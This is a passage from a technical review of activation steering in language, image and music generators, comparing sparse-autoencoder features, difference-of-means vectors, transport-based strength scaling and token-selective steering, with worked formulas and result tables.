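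The comparison with LoRA is less secure because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels than on the original ones, and LoRA might have too. The selection also leaves out every concept without a good match, so a user's own concept may not be among the 50. With a different set of autoencoders, the method did not steer a Llama model well.

Some low scores are judging errors. A feature labelled "training" made the model draw a very poor house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, even though the word relates to training.

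It is less clear that testing features by their output solves the problem. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference to Jørgensen and Hansen's results. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested the output score as a filter on 500 of AxBench's concepts and compared it with a new filter, in which an AI model considers both what activates a feature and what the feature does. The new filter gave results 23.2 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than the output score, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6 per cent worse than not filtering. Even with the new filter, the average score was about 0.17 (up from 0.14), far below what prompting achieved in AxBench.

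Most of the disagreement, then, is about how freely the experimenter can choose features and strengths. Steering usually fails with a random feature and a doubtful label, but it can work well when the experimenter can choose. A difference of means doesn't depend on finding a good feature, because the examples define what it should do. It can also capture a change that involves many features at once, such as JSON formatting. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that in images the dense direction usually made a stronger edit than the best single feature.

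### A strength with a fixed scale

All of these methods leave the user to find a suitable strength. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tried to give it a natural scale. For each activation they collect values from runs without the concept and from runs with it, sort both lists, and fit a straight-line rule that turns the first list into the second:

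T(a) = ω × a + β

Suppose a unit's values are 1, 2 and 3 without flowers, and 4, 6 and 8 with them. The rule T(a) = 2a + 2 maps the first list exactly onto the second. Difference-of-means steering, the special case in which the slope ω is 1, would add 4 to each value, giving 5, 6 and 7. These have the right average but are too close together.

The strength λ then sets how far to go from the old value to the new one:

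a′ = (1 − λ) × a + λ × T(a)

At λ = 0.5, a value of 3 becomes 5.5, and at λ = 1 it becomes 8. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the rules one layer at a time, because changing one layer alters the next layer's inputs.

In a test with seven concepts on a Gemma 2 model, text generated with the new rule was most likely to contain the concept at λ ≈ 1, and larger values quickly made the text worse. The best multiplier was about 2.5 for a plain difference of means and about 5 for another method. The new rule was no stronger than the difference of means on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. It reduced the share of toxic replies from 4.17 to 0.56 per cent, and the difference of means reduced it to 0.54 per cent.

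The same procedure worked on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. To learn a style such as watercolour or cyberpunk, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the activations for 2,048 captions with and without words for the style. At full strength on SDXL, CLIP classified about 95 per cent of pictures as having the style, up from 12 per cent, and the pictures kept about 80 per cent of their similarity to the original caption. They also removed pink elephants from pictures whose prompts excluded them, the same kind of request as "a room without a cat".

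This is good evidence that one scale can work for both kinds of model. But the method averages the activations over all positions when it learns a rule, then applies that rule to the whole picture. The rule also treats each activation separately, although a concept may depend on how several vary together.

### Steering music

Music generators give the user even less control through words. Someone can ask for a fast rock song but not for the same song slightly slower, because a changed prompt produces a different song. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues looked for the layers where a small change would have the right effect.

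They used activation patching on three music diffusion models. The program generates a track from one prompt, for example one with a violin, and saves what each cross-attention layer takes from the words. It then generates a track from a prompt with a trumpet but gives a single layer the saved violin information. The layer's impact is

(similarity with one layer swapped − similarity with none) ÷ (similarity with all swapped − similarity with none)

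where similarity means how well the track matches the word "violin". If it is 0.20 with no layers swapped, 0.34 with one and 0.40 with all of them, that layer's impact is 0.7.

Staniszewski and colleagues found that the same few neighbouring layers in each audio model largely controlled vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genre: two of 24 layers in Ace-Step, three of 24 in Stable Audio Open and seven of 64 in AudioLDM2. When they steered every layer except these, the concept hardly appeared. They contrast this with image generators, where different kinds of concept tend to depend on different layers.

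For the main comparison, they steered nine concepts in Ace-Step, using a separate vector for each denoising step. Raising the strength brings a track closer to the concept but preserves less of the original, so they plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve. MuQ and CLAP, two audio counterparts of CLIP, supplied the similarities. Higher is better:

| Method | MuQ | CLAP |
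|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen layers | 0.118 | 0.070 |
| Difference of means, chosen layers | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Concept Sliders (extra weights) | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Switching to a new prompt partway | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| FreeSliders (altered noise predictions) | 0.079 | 0.049 |

The margins of error are between 0.009 and 0.019, so sparse autoencoders' lead over the difference of means is uncertain. As measured by CLAP, sparse autoencoders are level with Concept Sliders. The benefit of choosing the right layers is clearer, since restricting the difference of means to those layers improved its score by about 40 per cent on both measures. Concept Sliders got worse under the same restriction, perhaps because their training adds new mechanisms to the model rather than relying on existing ones.

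In a study, 32 listeners rated the difference of means in the chosen layers highest for adding the concept without spoiling the track, at 3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for the sparse autoencoder. They preferred steering only the chosen layers to steering all layers in 47 per cent of comparisons, and preferred steering all layers in 15 per cent. The study did not include Concept Sliders, the closest method by CLAP score.

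Staniszewski and colleagues also added two or three vectors at once, which few image studies have tried. Piano with violin worked nearly as well as a single concept, with an area of 0.114 for the sparse autoencoder. Piano with a female voice reached only 0.027, and the best method for that pair reached 0.034. These pairs differ from a colour and a flower, but they suggest that two features that work separately may not work together.

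### Masks for pictures, gates for text

An image generator computes all the positions in a picture together and revises them at every denoising step. A user can so choose in advance where the flowers go, and if steering produces an odd shape at one step, later steps may correct it. Music diffusion works the same way, except that its positions are moments in time. A mask could therefore limit the steering to one verse of a song, although Staniszewski and colleagues steered whole tracks.

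A language model normally can't revise a token after writing it. It calculates each token from all the earlier ones, so a push that changes the third word also changes what the model is likely to write in every later word. This is why Xie's brief push at the start of an answer could alter the whole solution, and why a bad early word does lasting damage. The user also can't mark where a concept belongs beforehand, as they could by outlining a region of an image, because the text doesn't exist yet.

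It also makes off-target changes harder to measure. Researchers can compare everything outside the mask in a picture with the original. Two texts that diverge at the third word can't be matched position by position, so researchers have to rely on judges and general measures of fluency.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, decide during the writing which tokens to steer:

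h′ = h + m × α × v

As with the mask in D-Scope, m is 1 for a token that gets the push and 0 for one that doesn't, but here the program sets m automatically, within a limit such as 20 per cent of the tokens. The direction v is the scaled sum of several feature directions.

Their simpler rule measures how far each token's activations already point in the desired direction and steers the tokens where they do so least, because pushing an already sad sentence towards sadness has little benefit. SAeUron also acts only at selected positions when it removes something from a picture.

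The second rule has a memory. For each token, it calculates the shortfall e, which is the gap between the desired and the actual alignment, and keeps a running average ē of recent shortfalls. It then steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁ × e + κ₂ × ē

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose that p₀ is 0.2, κ₁ is 0.1, κ₂ is 0.3, and each new shortfall counts for half of the running average. After shortfalls of 0, 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the probability is 0.7. After 2, 2 and 2, the average is 1.75 and the probability about 0.93. The simpler rule would treat the last token the same way in both cases, but the second reacts more strongly when the text has been off course for a while.

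Eshraghi and colleagues tested both rules on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, steering the models to reduce toxicity or add fear or sadness. Every method used the same direction and strength, so only the choice of tokens differed. When they steered a small share of the tokens, their rules changed the text two to three times as much as random choice did. When they steered about half the tokens, the rule with memory achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the emotional change from steering all of them.

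They also checked whether Gemma 2 could still follow ordinary instructions while they steered it away from toxicity. Two AI judges compared each reply with the unsteered one. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and lower usually means more fluent:

| Tokens steered | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
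| All | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Half, at random | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Half, simpler rule | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Half, rule with memory | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Steering every token nearly doubled the perplexity, while the two rules barely raised it. Memory made little difference here, and both judges slightly preferred the simpler rule. Eshraghi and colleagues found that memory helped mainly at small budgets, where a wasted push matters most.
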